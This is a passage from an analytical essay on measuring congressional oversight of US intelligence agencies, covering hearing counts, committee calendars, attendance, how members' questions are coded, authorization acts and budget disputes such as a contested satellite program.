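The number of oversight letters also varied more with the president's party than the number of hearings did. The Democrats controlled the House throughout, and when a Democratic president replaced a Republican one, oversight hearings fell by about 20 percent, from 405 to 323, while oversight letters fell by roughly two thirds. Counting letters is of little use for studying the intelligence committees, however, because their letters to agencies are probably often classified.

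Selin and Moore use the broadest measure. They studied the House and Senate committees with the broadest oversight duties from 1999 to 2021, and counted 3,061 hearings, 744 written reports and 6,248 documents sent to the committees by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Hearings were less than a third of the total, and only 42 percent of the reports had any connection to a hearing, so a hearing count misses many investigations. The total is also crude, because it counts very different items equally. One report noted in a single page that the Energy Department had planned to buy $13,000 treadmills, while another ran to 3,592 pages.

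These differences in method would considerably change the count of an intelligence committee's oversight hearings. In April 2026 the House committee scheduled at least three closed hearings on the agencies' budgets, according to POPVOX's *Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, which tracks the committee's meetings. One was titled "Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request" and covered the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a Pentagon intelligence office. McGrath would count a hearing with that title because his keywords include "budget request", but Reynolds and Maehr would not, because they excluded reviews of agency budgets. MacDonald would want to read the chair's opening statement, which is secret.

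Keywords can also lead to the correct classification by accident. Another of these sessions appears in the listing as a "Budget Hearing for the Federal Bureau of Investigation". McGrath's list would match that title only because the bureau's name contains the word "investigation".

### The Senate committee's calendar in 2025 and 2026

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's meeting titles are even less informative. The table counts the meetings the committee listed on its website over two periods totaling almost ten months.

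| Period | Closed briefings | Open hearings |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 to September 4, 2025 | 25 | 2 |
| November 4, 2025 to March 18, 2026 | 18 | 2 |
| Both periods | 43 | 4 |

All 43 closed entries are titled "Closed Briefing: Intelligence Matters". Three of the four open hearings were on nominations to senior posts, and the fourth was the annual hearing on worldwide threats. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed at least eight more closed briefings between April 14 and May 20, 2026.

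Nominations also dominate the open hearings over a longer period. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed eight open nomination hearings between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. These hearings let senators question future agency heads in public, but the Constitution requires the Senate to consider nominees, and the president decides when to nominate someone. The number of hearings therefore depends more on vacancies than on how closely the committee watches the agencies.

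An open hearing may not be about an agency's conduct either. In December 2026 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence posted one on how criminal organizations linked to China threaten Americans. Judging by the title alone, MacDonald might well have put it in the same category as the hearing on car insurance.

A researcher would count four hearings in the two periods by including only meetings that the committee itself calls hearings, and 47 by including every meeting. The counting rule also affects how the committee compares with others. The Lugar Center counted 91 hearings for 2019 and 2020, 85 of them closed. By Selin and Moore's figures, the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which they consider one of the two most active overseers in Congress, averaged about 84 hearings per two-year Congress. The intelligence committee's total is similar if closed sessions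 count, and far lower if they don't.

That result is hard to reconcile with Zegart's ranking. The Senate committee may have met more often by 2019 than in the years she sampled, or the Lugar Center may have counted briefings that she left out.

#### What the title reveals

An entry called "Closed Briefing: Intelligence Matters" shows only that the committee planned to meet in private on a certain day. Taken together, the entries show that the committee met about once a week, counting its open hearings, and that 39 of the 43 closed briefings fell on a Tuesday or Wednesday afternoon. The briefings seem to have had a regular slot, which fits police-patrol oversight better than fire-alarm oversight. A regular slot would fit a committee that passively listens to agency presentations just as well.

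For the open threats hearing in March 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence named the subject and all five witnesses, including the heads of the CIA and the FBI. The 43 other entries don't show which agency was involved, what the subject was, how long the meeting lasted or whether anyone asked a difficult question. A researcher could therefore apply MacDonald's witness count only to the March entry.

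Speakers at a closed session may come from outside the agencies. In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang to appear for classified hearing with House Intelligence Committee* reported that the head of the chip company would be a witness.

A committee can keep a hearing secret without giving it a title this vague. A subcommittee of Senate Armed Services announced a closed briefing in May 2026 "on cyber operations and readiness" and specified the two quarters it would cover, according to another issue of the record copied by congress.wiki. The House intelligence committee names the agencies whose budgets it reviews in private. The Senate intelligence committee could probably reveal as much without harm. Its failure to do so makes it less open to the public but is very weak evidence about how it treats the agencies.

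### From few hearings to weak scrutiny

A low hearing count can suggest weak scrutiny, because members can't test an agency's claims without questioning its officials, and hearings are the best-known setting for that. A committee that holds a quarter as many hearings as its peers has probably asked far fewer questions.

Comparing the House intelligence committee with its "peers" is difficult because their jurisdictions differ in breadth. Energy and Commerce held 77 hearings in 2005, but it covers health, energy, clean air and consumer protection, among other things. In MacDonald's data, the committee held 28 hearings on the Energy Department's budget between 1981 and 2018, less than one a year, and 33 on the Clean Air Act between 1971 and 2011. A very busy committee can thus look at any one agency or law quite rarely. The House intelligence committee's 23 hearings were presumably almost all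 about intelligence, so the CIA may have faced more hearings than the Energy Department did.

This weakens Zegart's comparison a good deal, though it doesn't prove that 23 hearings were enough. Intelligence also covers many agencies and some very expensive programs. A fairer measure would divide hearings by the number of agencies or the amount of money a committee oversees. It would also include other committees' hearings, because Armed Services may hold a hearing on a Pentagon intelligence agency that doesn't count toward the intelligence committee's total.

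Subcommittees are another possible explanation, since they let a committee hold several hearings at once. McGrath found more hearing days in the years when a reform known as the Subcommittee Bill of Rights gave subcommittees more independence, but the effect disappeared once he controlled for lasting differences between committees. The House intelligence committee now has five subcommittees, so it could hold parallel hearings.

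#### Work that takes place elsewhere

A low count would also mislead if the committee did its work in other ways. In 2019 the House Oversight Committee began investigating a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. Its staff examined posts and emails, fought the administration for unredacted records and published a report more than two years later. The committee never held a hearing on the group, so a count of hearings would miss the whole investigation.

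The staff of the intelligence committees may do similar work out of sight, but they have had less help with it than the staff of other committees. In Selin and Moore's data, the largest category by far was material from the Government Accountability Office. Zegart reported in 2011 that the office had been unable to audit the CIA and many other intelligence agencies for more than forty years. So unseen work probably did not make up for all the missing hearings, at least in the years Zegart studied.

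Hearings may also be overrated. A former congressional and White House staff member told Selin and Moore that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics." Other staff members described them as a way to present a story after the real investigation is over. If so, closed sessions have an advantage, because members have no cameras to perform for and might use the time to learn. But members also have less reason to prepare for closed sessions, since voters can't see whether they did.

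#### Few hearings because everyone agrees

McGrath argues that few hearings need not mean that legislators have given up their role, because a committee has little reason to investigate an agency that already does what the committee wants. His data support this. Committees averaged about 24 hearing days a year when the other party held the White House and 18 when their own party did. His model also predicts that, under a president of the other party, a House committee would go from about 25 hearing days to 39 if its ideological distance from the president rose from 0.4 to 0.8 on a standard scale based on voting records.

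Party control alone doesn't explain how many hearings committees held. From 1955 to 1961, a Democratic Congress faced Eisenhower, a Republican, but committees averaged only about 15 hearing days a year. Under Nixon and Ford, from 1969 to 1974, they averaged 23.5. McGrath attributes the difference to the average ideological distance between the committees and the president, which had more than doubled.

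His argument is a good reason not to equate few hearings with neglect, but it doesn't rule out capture. His model takes legislators' preferences as given and assumes they do well when an agency produces the policy they prefer. A captured committee also agrees with its agency, so it would hold few hearings for the same reason as a committee that agreed on the merits. McGrath also used the president's ideology as a stand-in for the agency's, so his data can't show when a committee sides with an agency against the president.

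Hearing counts are therefore most useful for spotting neglect, in a committee that hardly ever meets in any form and whose staff produce nothing.

#### Hearings and briefings

The Senate committee's 43 closed meetings were all briefings, at least by title. At a hearing, members take testimony from witnesses, usually for a formal record. A briefing is generally less formal and mainly meant to pass on information. The line isn't sharp, since senators can ask hostile questions at a briefing and read out friendly ones at a hearing. Still, the difference matters because the law requires the agencies to keep the committees informed, so a full calendar of briefings may show only that the agencies are complying.

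Zegart warns against confusing briefings with oversight. She argues that even if the executive branch told Congress everything immediately, oversight might not improve much, because the value of a briefing depends on the questions members ask. An agency may welcome frequent briefings because they give it regular chances to explain its programs in its own terms. A captured committee could therefore receive more briefings than an adversarial one.

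MacDonald's witness count wouldn't solve this problem, even if the committee published its witness lists. It worked for Energy and Commerce because many of that committee's hearings had no officials, whereas agency officials are probably the usual speakers at intelligence briefings. Their presence can also be a sign of cooperation. Reynolds and Maehr found that agency officials made up 43 percent of the witnesses at House oversight hearings when the other party held the White House, and 51 percent when the majority's own party did, although the House was doing less oversight by then. Earlier research suggests this is because legislators who share the president's party have a better chance of passing laws, so they call officials who can help them write good ones.

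To judge a closed briefing, an outsider would need to know who asked for it, which members came and what they asked.

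## Attendance and the questions members ask

From 1975 to 1990, Loch Johnson tracked whether members of the intelligence committees attended public hearings and what they asked the CIA's witnesses. He published the full study in a 1994 book chapter, "Playing Ball with the CIA", and summarized it in 2003. More of the study's numbers appear in Milward's 2005 master's thesis, *Committee Turnover and the Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, which Johnson supervised.

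### Who turns up

Johnson concluded that "a good many legislators failed to show up for work". On average, about a third of members attended a routine hearing. Many more came when the subject was a scandal and television crews were there.

Milward continued the count and found that 40.8 percent of members attended open hearings from 1995 to 2002. She also reports that attendance on the Senate committee fell as low as 7 percent under Barry Goldwater, who said publicly that the committee was unnecessary and that the Senate should abolish it. It rose as high as 93 percent under David Boren, an Oklahoma Democrat who chaired the committee from 1987 to 1992. On a committee of 15, those figures mean one senator and 14 senators. A Senate committee usually needs only one member present to take testimony, so a researcher counting hearings would count both sessions equally.

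The extreme attendance figures probably exaggerate the difference between the chairmen. Milward counts only seven open hearings in Goldwater's four years and 18 in Boren's six, so one badly timed hearing could produce a very low figure.

Average attendance of a third may be normal for Congress. Napolio and Rezaee (2020), in *Extremists and Participation in Congressional Oversight Hearings*, used transcripts from 1999 to 2016 to find that members of ordinary standing committees spoke at an average of 25 to 30 percent of their committees' full hearings. Speaking is a stricter test than attending, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the intelligence committees were unusually lax. The Washington Examiner's *Many House members miss more than two-thirds of their committee meetings* gives the example of Representative Jim Cooper, who was marked present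 at seven of 78 hearings in the records of the House's main oversight committee.

Members sit on several committees that meet at the same time, so they have to choose which to attend. In 1992, House Democrats put several younger members on the intelligence committee because the older ones had too many other assignments.

Low attendance is a reasonable indicator of neglect, as long as it is compared with attendance at other committees and not with a perfect record. Like other measures of activity, attendance can't reveal capture, since a member who wants to help the CIA also has good reasons to come.

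Outsiders mostly have to rely on the committee's own account of attendance at closed sessions. A staff director on the House committee told Johnson that about 70 percent of its members attended while Porter Goss was chairman. The Washington Examiner could not get the committee's minutes, and a spokesman for Michele Bachmann, a member, said that she always attended. Both claims may be true, but both came from people with a reason to make attendance sound good.

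Researchers can count attendance if a committee releases its transcripts. In 2019 the House intelligence committee and two others took depositions behind closed doors for the first impeachment of President Trump, and later published most of the transcripts. Roll Call counted every member who was listed as present or asked a question in them. Only a fifth of the committees' 104 members had taken part in most of the sessions, even though the impeachment was the biggest political story in the country. The count could have missed members who arrived late and said nothing.

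### Hardball and softball

Johnson sorted the questions into "hardball" and "softball". Members use hardball questions to cross-examine a witness in detail about how a program has performed, while softball questions are easy ones that the witness answers in a way that flatters the agency.

According to Milward, 39 percent of the questions in the Senate were hardballs and about 10 percent were very adversarial. Hardballs were a majority in only three years, 1975 (57 percent), 1987 (59 percent) and 1989 (57 percent).

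These peaks are weaker evidence about the permanent Senate committee than they seem. The questioners in 1975 were members of the Church Committee, because the permanent committee didn't exist yet. The 1987 figure includes the special panel that investigated the Iran-contra affair, the secret arms sales to Iran that helped fund rebels in Nicaragua. Congress set up both bodies to look for wrongdoing, so it is not surprising that they asked many hard questions. Only the 1989 peak comes entirely from the permanent committee, then under Boren, and it is based on very few sessions. Milward counted five open hearings for 1989 and 1990 together.

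Neither Johnson's summary nor Milward's thesis gives percentages for the House, but Johnson says his results support another scholar's judgment that the Senate committee was the more adversarial of the two.

It is hard to know whether 39 percent is low. Nobody seems to have coded the questions of the agriculture or armed services committees in the same way, so there is no baseline like the one for attendance. With only two categories, coders also have to assign plain requests for information to one or the other. A senator who asks how many translators the CIA employs isn't flattering the agency, and may need the number to ask a harder question later.

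Admiral Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, thought the questions were too soft. He told the House committee in 1987 that Congress "could have been more rigorous with me". He had left office by then, so he risked nothing by saying this. His testimony is still useful, because a witness knows which hard questions he wasn't asked.

### Coding three questions

The published summaries describe the two kinds of question but give no rules for borderline cases. An invented hearing shows why such rules matter. Senators put three questions in open session to the director of the agency from the earlier example, whose satellite is late and over budget. One coder judges each question by its tone, and the other by whether an honest answer could hurt the agency.

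| Question | Coder who judges tone | Coder who judges the effect on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you tell the public what your officers risk to keep this country safe?" | Softball | Softball |
| "In March you said the satellite would cost $2 billion. It now costs $3 billion. When did you find out, and why didn't you tell us?" | Hardball | Hardball |
| "Why has this administration let your satellite fall three years behind by starving it of money?" | Hardball | Softball |

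The coders disagree about the last question. It is angry and specific, but the member is accusing the president of failure, so the director can agree and ask for more money.

The first coder classifies 67 percent of the questions as hardballs, and the second 33 percent. That gap is wider than the one between Johnson's Senate average and his peaks. The coders can also disagree about what counts as one question. If they count the question about the cost as two, because it asks both when and why, their figures become 75 and 50 percent.

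Researchers usually check for this problem by having two people code the same material and measuring how well they agree. These two agree on two questions out of three, but given how often each coder uses each label, they would agree about 44 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.67 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.4. Researchers often want at least 0.7. Three questions are far too few for a real test, but a long hearing that split in the same proportions would get the same score.

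The second coder's rule is better for detecting capture, since a captured member may be very rude to everyone except the agency. Her rule is harder to apply, though. "Is the satellite still on schedule?" sounds mild, but it is a tough question if the senator has just read a secret report saying it is two years late. A coder working from the public transcript wouldn't know about the report.

Coding members' questions also leaves out the answers they get. A senior staff member told Johnson that CIA officers "flat lied" to the Senate committee in 1995 and 1996, when it was looking into the agency's ties to a military officer in Guatemala. The senators who asked about Guatemala would score well on hardball even though they didn't get the truth. Johnson thinks later overseers learned from the Iran-contra affair, when Lee Hamilton believed false denials, to put suspects under oath and to check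 even sworn testimony.

Witnesses can also use up the time. At a 2002 hearing on the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet had ten minutes for his opening remarks and spoke for fifty, although the chairman asked him to shorten them. House members normally have five minutes each to question a witness, so an evasive witness has a good chance of outlasting a follow-up. House committees can also let their staff lawyers question a witness for much longer. Co-Equal (2019) describes a long history of this practice and notes that Attorney General William Barr refused to appear before the House Judiciary Committee in 2019 after it told him to expect an hour of staff questioning. His refusal suggests that long questioning by one prepared person worries witnesses more than a series of short turns. If so, the length of an exchange might be as good a sign of a serious committee as the share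 of hardball questions.

### A milder verdict on cyber hearings

Ralph Corey reached a more favorable conclusion by using different criteria. In *Crossing the Rubicon* (2014), a master's thesis that also analyzed the Senate committee's votes, he reviewed what senators said about cyber issues at open hearings from 2003 to 2013. He judged the committee on whether it gave the agencies strategic guidance, made sure they obeyed the Constitution, was active in legislating, and provided public advocacy, rather than sorting the senators' questions into hard and soft.

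Corey found that the committee did well on public advocacy and dealt actively with constitutional questions, but did badly on strategic guidance. He blames this mostly on the difficulty of the subject, where technology changes fast and effective laws are lacking, and only slightly on party differences. He found the discussion at the hearings productive and bipartisan, and presents his research as a reply to people who think the committee is dysfunctional or irrelevant.

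His criteria explain part of the difference. Three of them closely match the tasks that Amy Zegart's interviewees gave to overseers. None closely matches examining and improving current programs, the task that most requires a committee to test what an agency says. If public advocacy means explaining the agencies' work to voters, a high score on it is no better evidence about capture than a member's praise for the CIA on television.

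Corey's evidence on the Constitution is more useful, because agencies usually dislike questions about whether a program is legal. But a senator can raise a legal concern in public and then accept the first reassurance. Corey also saw only a small part of the committee's work. Milward counted two open hearings and 108 closed ones in 2003 and 2004, the first two years Corey covers.

Corey and Johnson could both be right, because a committee can discuss a problem politely, intelligently and across party lines without ever making an agency uncomfortable.

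### Hard questions after the damage

The share of hardball questions would be useful as a warning only if it indicated something about a committee before a scandal broke, but its peaks in 1975 and 1987 came after scandals. Johnson (2007), in *Handbook of Intelligence Studies*, describes a cycle in which a shock produces intense scrutiny that later fades.

This measure would have been hard to use as a warning of Iran-contra. By Milward's count, the Senate committee held one open hearing in 1985 and 1986, while the secret operation was running, and a single hearing can't show a trend in the questions senators ask.

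The 1989 peak fits this objection less well, since the Iran-contra scandal was more than two years old by then. Boren's chairmanship may explain the peak better. Milward describes him as an active chairman who built consensus and stopped leaks but was willing to oppose the executive branch in public. But the intelligence committees spent much of the period from 1988 to 1992 repairing weaknesses that the Iran-contra investigation had exposed, so the scandal was still affecting their work.

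Like a low hearing count, a low share in quiet years is ambiguous, because members may have looked and found little wrong. The most informative case would be a committee that asked hard questions about a program before any newspaper reported a problem with it.

### Questions for an audience

A member may also ask a hard question mainly to be seen asking it. Marvin Ott, who had worked on the Senate committee's staff, complained in *Secrecy Isn't the Washington Norm* (1997) that the committee had turned Anthony Lake's confirmation hearings into "a political circus". He thought the hearings were a symptom of intelligence oversight breaking down, yet a coder would probably have found many hardball questions in them. Walter Pincus, a longtime national security journalist, reports that more than one former intelligence chief has complained to him privately that members often use the public sessions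 for political purposes. Those chiefs aren't neutral judges, since they had to answer the questions, but Ott had no such reason to complain.

Partisanship could explain much of Johnson's result. In 1975, 1987 and 1989, Democrats controlled the Senate and a Republican was president, so partisan hostility would produce hard questions in exactly those years. Partisanship could also explain his finding that Republicans were especially inclined to defer to the executive branch. Republicans held the White House for 12 of the 16 years he studied, so they may have been deferring to their own president. Splitting the hardball share by party would show how the president's own party questioned the CIA, but the published summaries don't do this.

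Napolio and Rezaee argue that even grandstanding is useful, because agencies can learn from it what legislators want. They also found that members further from the political center take part in hearings more than moderates do. To rule out the possibility that such members are simply more talkative, they tracked how each legislator's participation changed as his or her relative position in Congress changed. The pattern also held at hearings with testimony from an inspector general or from Congress's own auditors, which are more likely to deal with how a program works. Napolio and Rezaee suggest that legislators on the fringes have less hope of passing laws, so oversight is a better use of their time.

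Their data exclude the intelligence committees, whose members party leaders choose with some care. But if the same holds there, a coder shouldn't discard a question because a fierce partisan asked it. The question about the satellite's cost in the invented hearing, for example, is a good one regardless of who asks it.

### Behind closed doors

Johnson coded public hearings, but the committees do most of their work in private. This would matter less if members behaved the same way in both settings. Milward justifies counting only open hearings by quoting a later book in which Johnson says that members' behavior "showed little variation" between the two.

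Johnson had some basis for this claim. He ran the staff of a House subcommittee on intelligence oversight from 1977 to 1979, according to his *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (2004), so he knew at least some closed sessions at first hand. If he is right that senators are just as tough without an audience, the worry that they are performing mostly goes away.

His own attendance figures make this hard to accept in full, though. Members attended the scandal hearings when cameras were there, so the audience affected whether they turned up. Some members also seem to have thought the setting mattered. Senator Richard Shelby complained in 2002 about "coziness" between the Senate committee and the agencies, and The Nation's *Chill on the Hill* quotes him as saying that some of his colleagues didn't want any public meetings.

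Members could be either gentler or harsher in closed hearings than in public ones. Without cameras, a member might stop feigning hostility, or might press harder because the answer can include secrets and nobody will embarrass the agency by reporting it. Johnson's coders would wrongly judge a committee to be captured if it was gentle in public and harsh in private.

Milward describes two of the private meetings at which Les Aspin and Roman Mazzoli pushed Edward Boland, the House committee's first chairman, toward tougher oversight. At the first, Turner presented a covert action that the president had approved. Mazzoli criticized it, Turner defended it forcefully, and Boland cut the argument short because he did not want "any adversarial proceedings" between the committee and the agencies. His remark was an unusually plain statement of the attitude that critics of the committees suspect, but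 outsiders can miss such exchanges because they happen in private.

At the second meeting, the staff director had arranged for someone to transcribe the discussion. Turner stopped his briefing and objected that a written record would endanger security. Boland, the chairman, agreed to do without one. Aspin, supported by Mazzoli, then demanded a vote, and they defeated Boland by one vote. If they had lost, researchers would have no transcript of that session to code, even after its secrets had stopped mattering.

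## Legislation and budget changes

A committee can ask an agency hard questions for years without changing anything the agency does. Laws and budgets bind the agency, so they should be better evidence than hard questions that a committee makes demands. Laws are easy to count because Congress publishes most of them, but budgets are harder to study because nearly all of the intelligence budget is secret.

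### Six bills a year

Zegart found that the Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year between 1985 and 2005, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations, 161 for Banking and 241 for Commerce.

These averages are probably a poor guide to how hard each committee worked. No committee can seriously debate 241 bills in a year, so the totals almost certainly include many that a committee received and ignored. Senators introduce bills on fishing, telephones and airlines because voters and companies ask for them, but few ask for bills on spy satellites. The count therefore partly measures demand from outside Congress.

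A bigger problem is that the intelligence committees put most of their legislation into a single bill, the annual intelligence authorization act. The House and Senate versions would each add one to Zegart's count, however many provisions they contain. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the 68 sections of the Senate version. The bill would require labels on AI output used in lethal targeting, forbid people with security clearances from using secret information to bet on prediction markets, and remove the time limit for prosecuting some kinds of espionage. It would also authorize the agencies' spending in a classified schedule with the force of law. The House version is similarly broad. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that its provisions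 affect all 18 intelligence agencies and that the House committee typically writes and debates most of the bill in private.

Counting a bill's sections wouldn't help much in measuring oversight, because sections differ widely in scope. One section of the Senate bill authorizes a year's spending on intelligence, and another extends bereavement leave to federal employees who lose an unborn child.

A count of enacted laws can miss an intelligence authorization act that is attached to another bill. The House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025) reports that the House passed the fiscal 2026 act in December 2025 as an attachment to the much larger defense authorization act. A researcher who credited each law to the committee behind the main bill would credit the intelligence act to the Armed Services Committee.

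### The years without an act

Congress is supposed to pass an intelligence authorization act every year, so a missing act is easier to interpret than a low number of bills. Fiscal 2006 was the first year since 1978 to end without one, according to a Senate committee report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. No act became law for fiscal 2007, 2008 or 2009 either.

Intelligence authorization acts resumed in 2010, although President Obama signed the one for fiscal 2010 a week after that fiscal year had ended. Congress then passed no act during fiscal 2018 or 2019, and covered both years in a combined act in December 2019. The fiscal 2026 act became law, and the Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would amend it. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved that bill by 14 votes to 3 on May 21, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version on July 20. Congress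 doesn't appear to have passed a final version by early December, two months into the fiscal year. That delay alone is not a bad sign, because the House passed the previous act ten weeks into its fiscal year.

The agencies kept their funding in the years when Congress passed no intelligence authorization act. The law requires Congress to authorize intelligence activities specifically, but Congress got around this with a provision in the defense appropriations acts that declared the money authorized. The agencies therefore avoided whatever conditions the intelligence committees had put in their bills.

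The Federation of American Scientists suggested in 2007 that the lack of an intelligence authorization act suited the CIA very well. That March, the agency had given a medal to Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee when it first failed to get an act passed, and had called his leadership "exemplary". Honoring an overseer after two unproductive years invites suspicion, but the CIA may have had other reasons to like Roberts. Without an act, the agencies also don't get any new powers they wanted it to include.

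Congress passed an intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2008 that would have limited CIA interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual, but President Bush vetoed it in March 2008. A researcher counting enacted bills would record the year as a failure of oversight, even though Congress had tried to impose a limit that the president strongly opposed.

Party control doesn't fully explain the years without a signed act either. Republicans controlled Congress when the gap began, but Democrats took over in January 2007 and still needed more than three years to get an act signed. This fits Zegart's view that the committees are weak mainly because of how Congress organizes itself.

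Passing an act doesn't prove that a committee has strengthened oversight. Zegart notes that Congress removed or weakened several key oversight measures in the 2010 act before passing it. The act made it possible for the Government Accountability Office to audit the intelligence agencies, but it let the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates those agencies, determine the office's role.

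Failure to pass the annual authorization act several years in a row is good evidence that a committee lacks influence. It is much weaker evidence of capture, because a captured committee would have reason to pass one every year to give the agency money and new powers.

### Laws that restrict and laws that enlarge

A researcher has to read the laws to tell whether a committee is adversarial or captured. The best-known restrictive laws are the Boland Amendments, named after Representative Edward Boland.

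In 1982 the intelligence committees limited CIA operations in Nicaragua in the classified annex to their authorization act. That December, Representative Edward Boland proposed the same limit in public, and the House accepted it by 411 votes to 0. The limit barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. The CIA continued to support the contra rebels, arguing that it was trying to stop weapons from reaching guerrillas in El Salvador. Congress capped the support at $24 million for fiscal 1984. In October 1984 it barred any agency involved in intelligence from supporting the rebels' military operations.

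All of these laws were restrictive, but some were stricter than others. The 1982 vote was unanimous partly because the limit left the CIA so much room to act. The 1984 ban allowed very little, and White House staff evaded it in what became the Iran-contra affair.

The Hughes-Ryan amendment barred spending on any covert action that the president hadn't explained to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

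Other laws give agencies more power, and a single bill can expand some powers while restricting others. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would deny police and subpoena powers to the Director of National Intelligence and bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on Americans. But it would also give the CIA law enforcement jurisdiction at some sites belonging to the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. The bill would let that office pay for joint activities with foreign countries, in limited circumstances with money that Congress hadn't appropriated. This last provision would slightly weaken Congress's control over the office's spending.

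Some provisions are hard to sort into these two groups. Two sections of the Senate bill turn the intelligence agencies' existing rules into law, including their standards for written analysis. These sections add little to what the agencies already have to do, so they are less restrictive than they look, although they would make the rules harder for a future director to drop. Other sections are hard to classify because a limit on one part of the intelligence bureaucracy may be what another part wanted. Some of them abolish positions and councils connected with the Director of National Intelligence, while another strengthens the National Security Agency's role in coordinating the interception of communications.

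The bill would also end some reports and briefings that the agencies must give Congress. The committee calls them unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. It may well be right, since useless reports take staff time away from useful ones, but a captured committee would probably give the same explanation.

The strongest evidence of adversarial oversight is a restriction that the committee passed over the agency's objections. Bush's veto made the executive branch's objection to the interrogation limit public, but agencies make most of their objections in private.

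### Three numbers for every program

A budget can show disagreement more precisely than a law because it gives a dollar amount for each program. The measure compares what an agency requested, what the intelligence committees authorized and what the appropriators provided. The difference between the request and the authorization shows how far the committees disagreed with the agency, and comparing the authorization with the appropriation shows whether the appropriators followed the committees.

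Suppose the agency with the late, expensive satellite asks for $10 billion. The intelligence committee decides to cancel the satellite and spend the money on translators and other programs, but the appropriators disagree.

| Program | Requested | Authorized | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | $1.0 billion | $0 | $0.9 billion |
| Everything else | $9.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $9.1 billion |
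| Total | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

The committee took $1 billion from the satellite and added $1 billion elsewhere, leaving the total unchanged. A comparison of totals would therefore show no gap, and a reader might conclude that the committee had rubber-stamped the request. A line-by-line comparison shows $2 billion in changes. Because the totals match, this sum counts each moved dollar twice, so the researcher halves it and finds that the committee tried to move $1 billion, or 10 percent of the budget. The same calculation for the appropriators gives $0.1 billion, or 1 percent. The agency kept 90 percent of the satellite money that the committee had voted to take away.

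In this example, the appropriators put $0.9 billion into a program whose authorized ceiling was zero. They aren't supposed to do this, but an appropriation is also a law, and Congress can override one law with another.

The agency's budget request is an imperfect baseline for this measure. It goes to Congress as part of the president's budget, so the agency may have wanted more than the White House allowed. If a committee then adds money, it may be siding with the agency against the president, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did when it rejected budget ceilings. An agency that expects a cut can also ask for more than it needs. If it needs $10 billion and requests $10.5 billion, a committee can cut the request by nearly 5 percent and still give the agency all the money it needs.

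### The satellite that the committee couldn't kill

A dispute of this kind became public in December 2004, when Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the Senate committee's vice chairman, objected on the Senate floor to a major classified program that he called "totally unjustified and very wasteful and dangerous to national security". Zegart reports that the committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end the program, and that the appropriations committees had overruled it both times. According to the *New York Times*, the program was a satellite system that could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather, and its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion.

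The Senate committee examined an expensive program, judged it a failure and tried to stop it, which is what adversarial oversight looks like. But the program still got its money, so the budget alone would have given the wrong impression of the committee. Rockefeller's speech alone might have been partisan, since he was a Democrat criticizing a program under a Republican president, but the votes had support from both parties. The chairman at the time was Roberts, who later received the CIA's medal.

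Only the critics' side of this dispute is well known. The appropriators may have believed that the satellite would work, or that the country needed it despite its faults, but they couldn't easily say so in public because the program was classified.

A congressional intelligence staff member told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs in five years, again with support from both parties. Two had ended by then, after being funded "longer than they should have been", and the committee was still fighting the third.

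### Why agencies go to the appropriators

Lee Hamilton testified that when he chaired the House intelligence committee, the intelligence agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" him and went to the appropriators. Tim Roemer, another former member, said the committee could study an issue for months or years, only for intelligence officials to take it to "two or three people on the Appropriations Committee".

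Secrecy makes these appeals easier. When John McCain was the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, he could object on the floor to anything he disliked in the defense appropriations bill and propose changes. A member of an intelligence committee may not find out in time what the appropriators have done, and can't describe the program publicly even if he does. The member could try to block the entire bill, but a staffer told Zegart that this wasn't realistic.

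The appropriators are also busy. The Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, which handles the intelligence budget, was responsible for $636.3 billion in fiscal 2010. It had 19 members and seven professional staff.

| Senate appropriations subcommittee, fiscal 2010 | Budget per legislator | Budget per professional staff member |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | $33.5 billion | $90.9 billion |
| Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education | $11.7 billion | $81.6 billion |
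| Veterans Affairs | $5.9 billion | $25.6 billion |
| Homeland Security | $2.9 billion | $14.3 billion |

In the House, each member of the defense subcommittee was responsible for even more, $39.8 billion. Senator Kit Bond, then the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman, said in 2007 that the Senate subcommittee usually got through the entire intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes". He had an interest in making his rivals look careless, but their workload makes his account plausible. That workload has since grown. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. If the subcommittee still had 19 members, each would be responsible for about $56 billion.

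An appropriator with twenty minutes to review a secret budget has little basis for refusing a request, so the appropriators' generosity could easily come from neglect. Capture is also possible, but it isn't needed to explain their approval.

These appeals are also some evidence that the intelligence committees are not captured. An agency has no reason to go around a committee that already does what the agency wants. If officials keep appealing to the appropriators about a program, they probably expect the intelligence committee to resist. But most of the evidence of these appeals comes from former members and staff of the intelligence committees, who may prefer to blame someone else for weak oversight.

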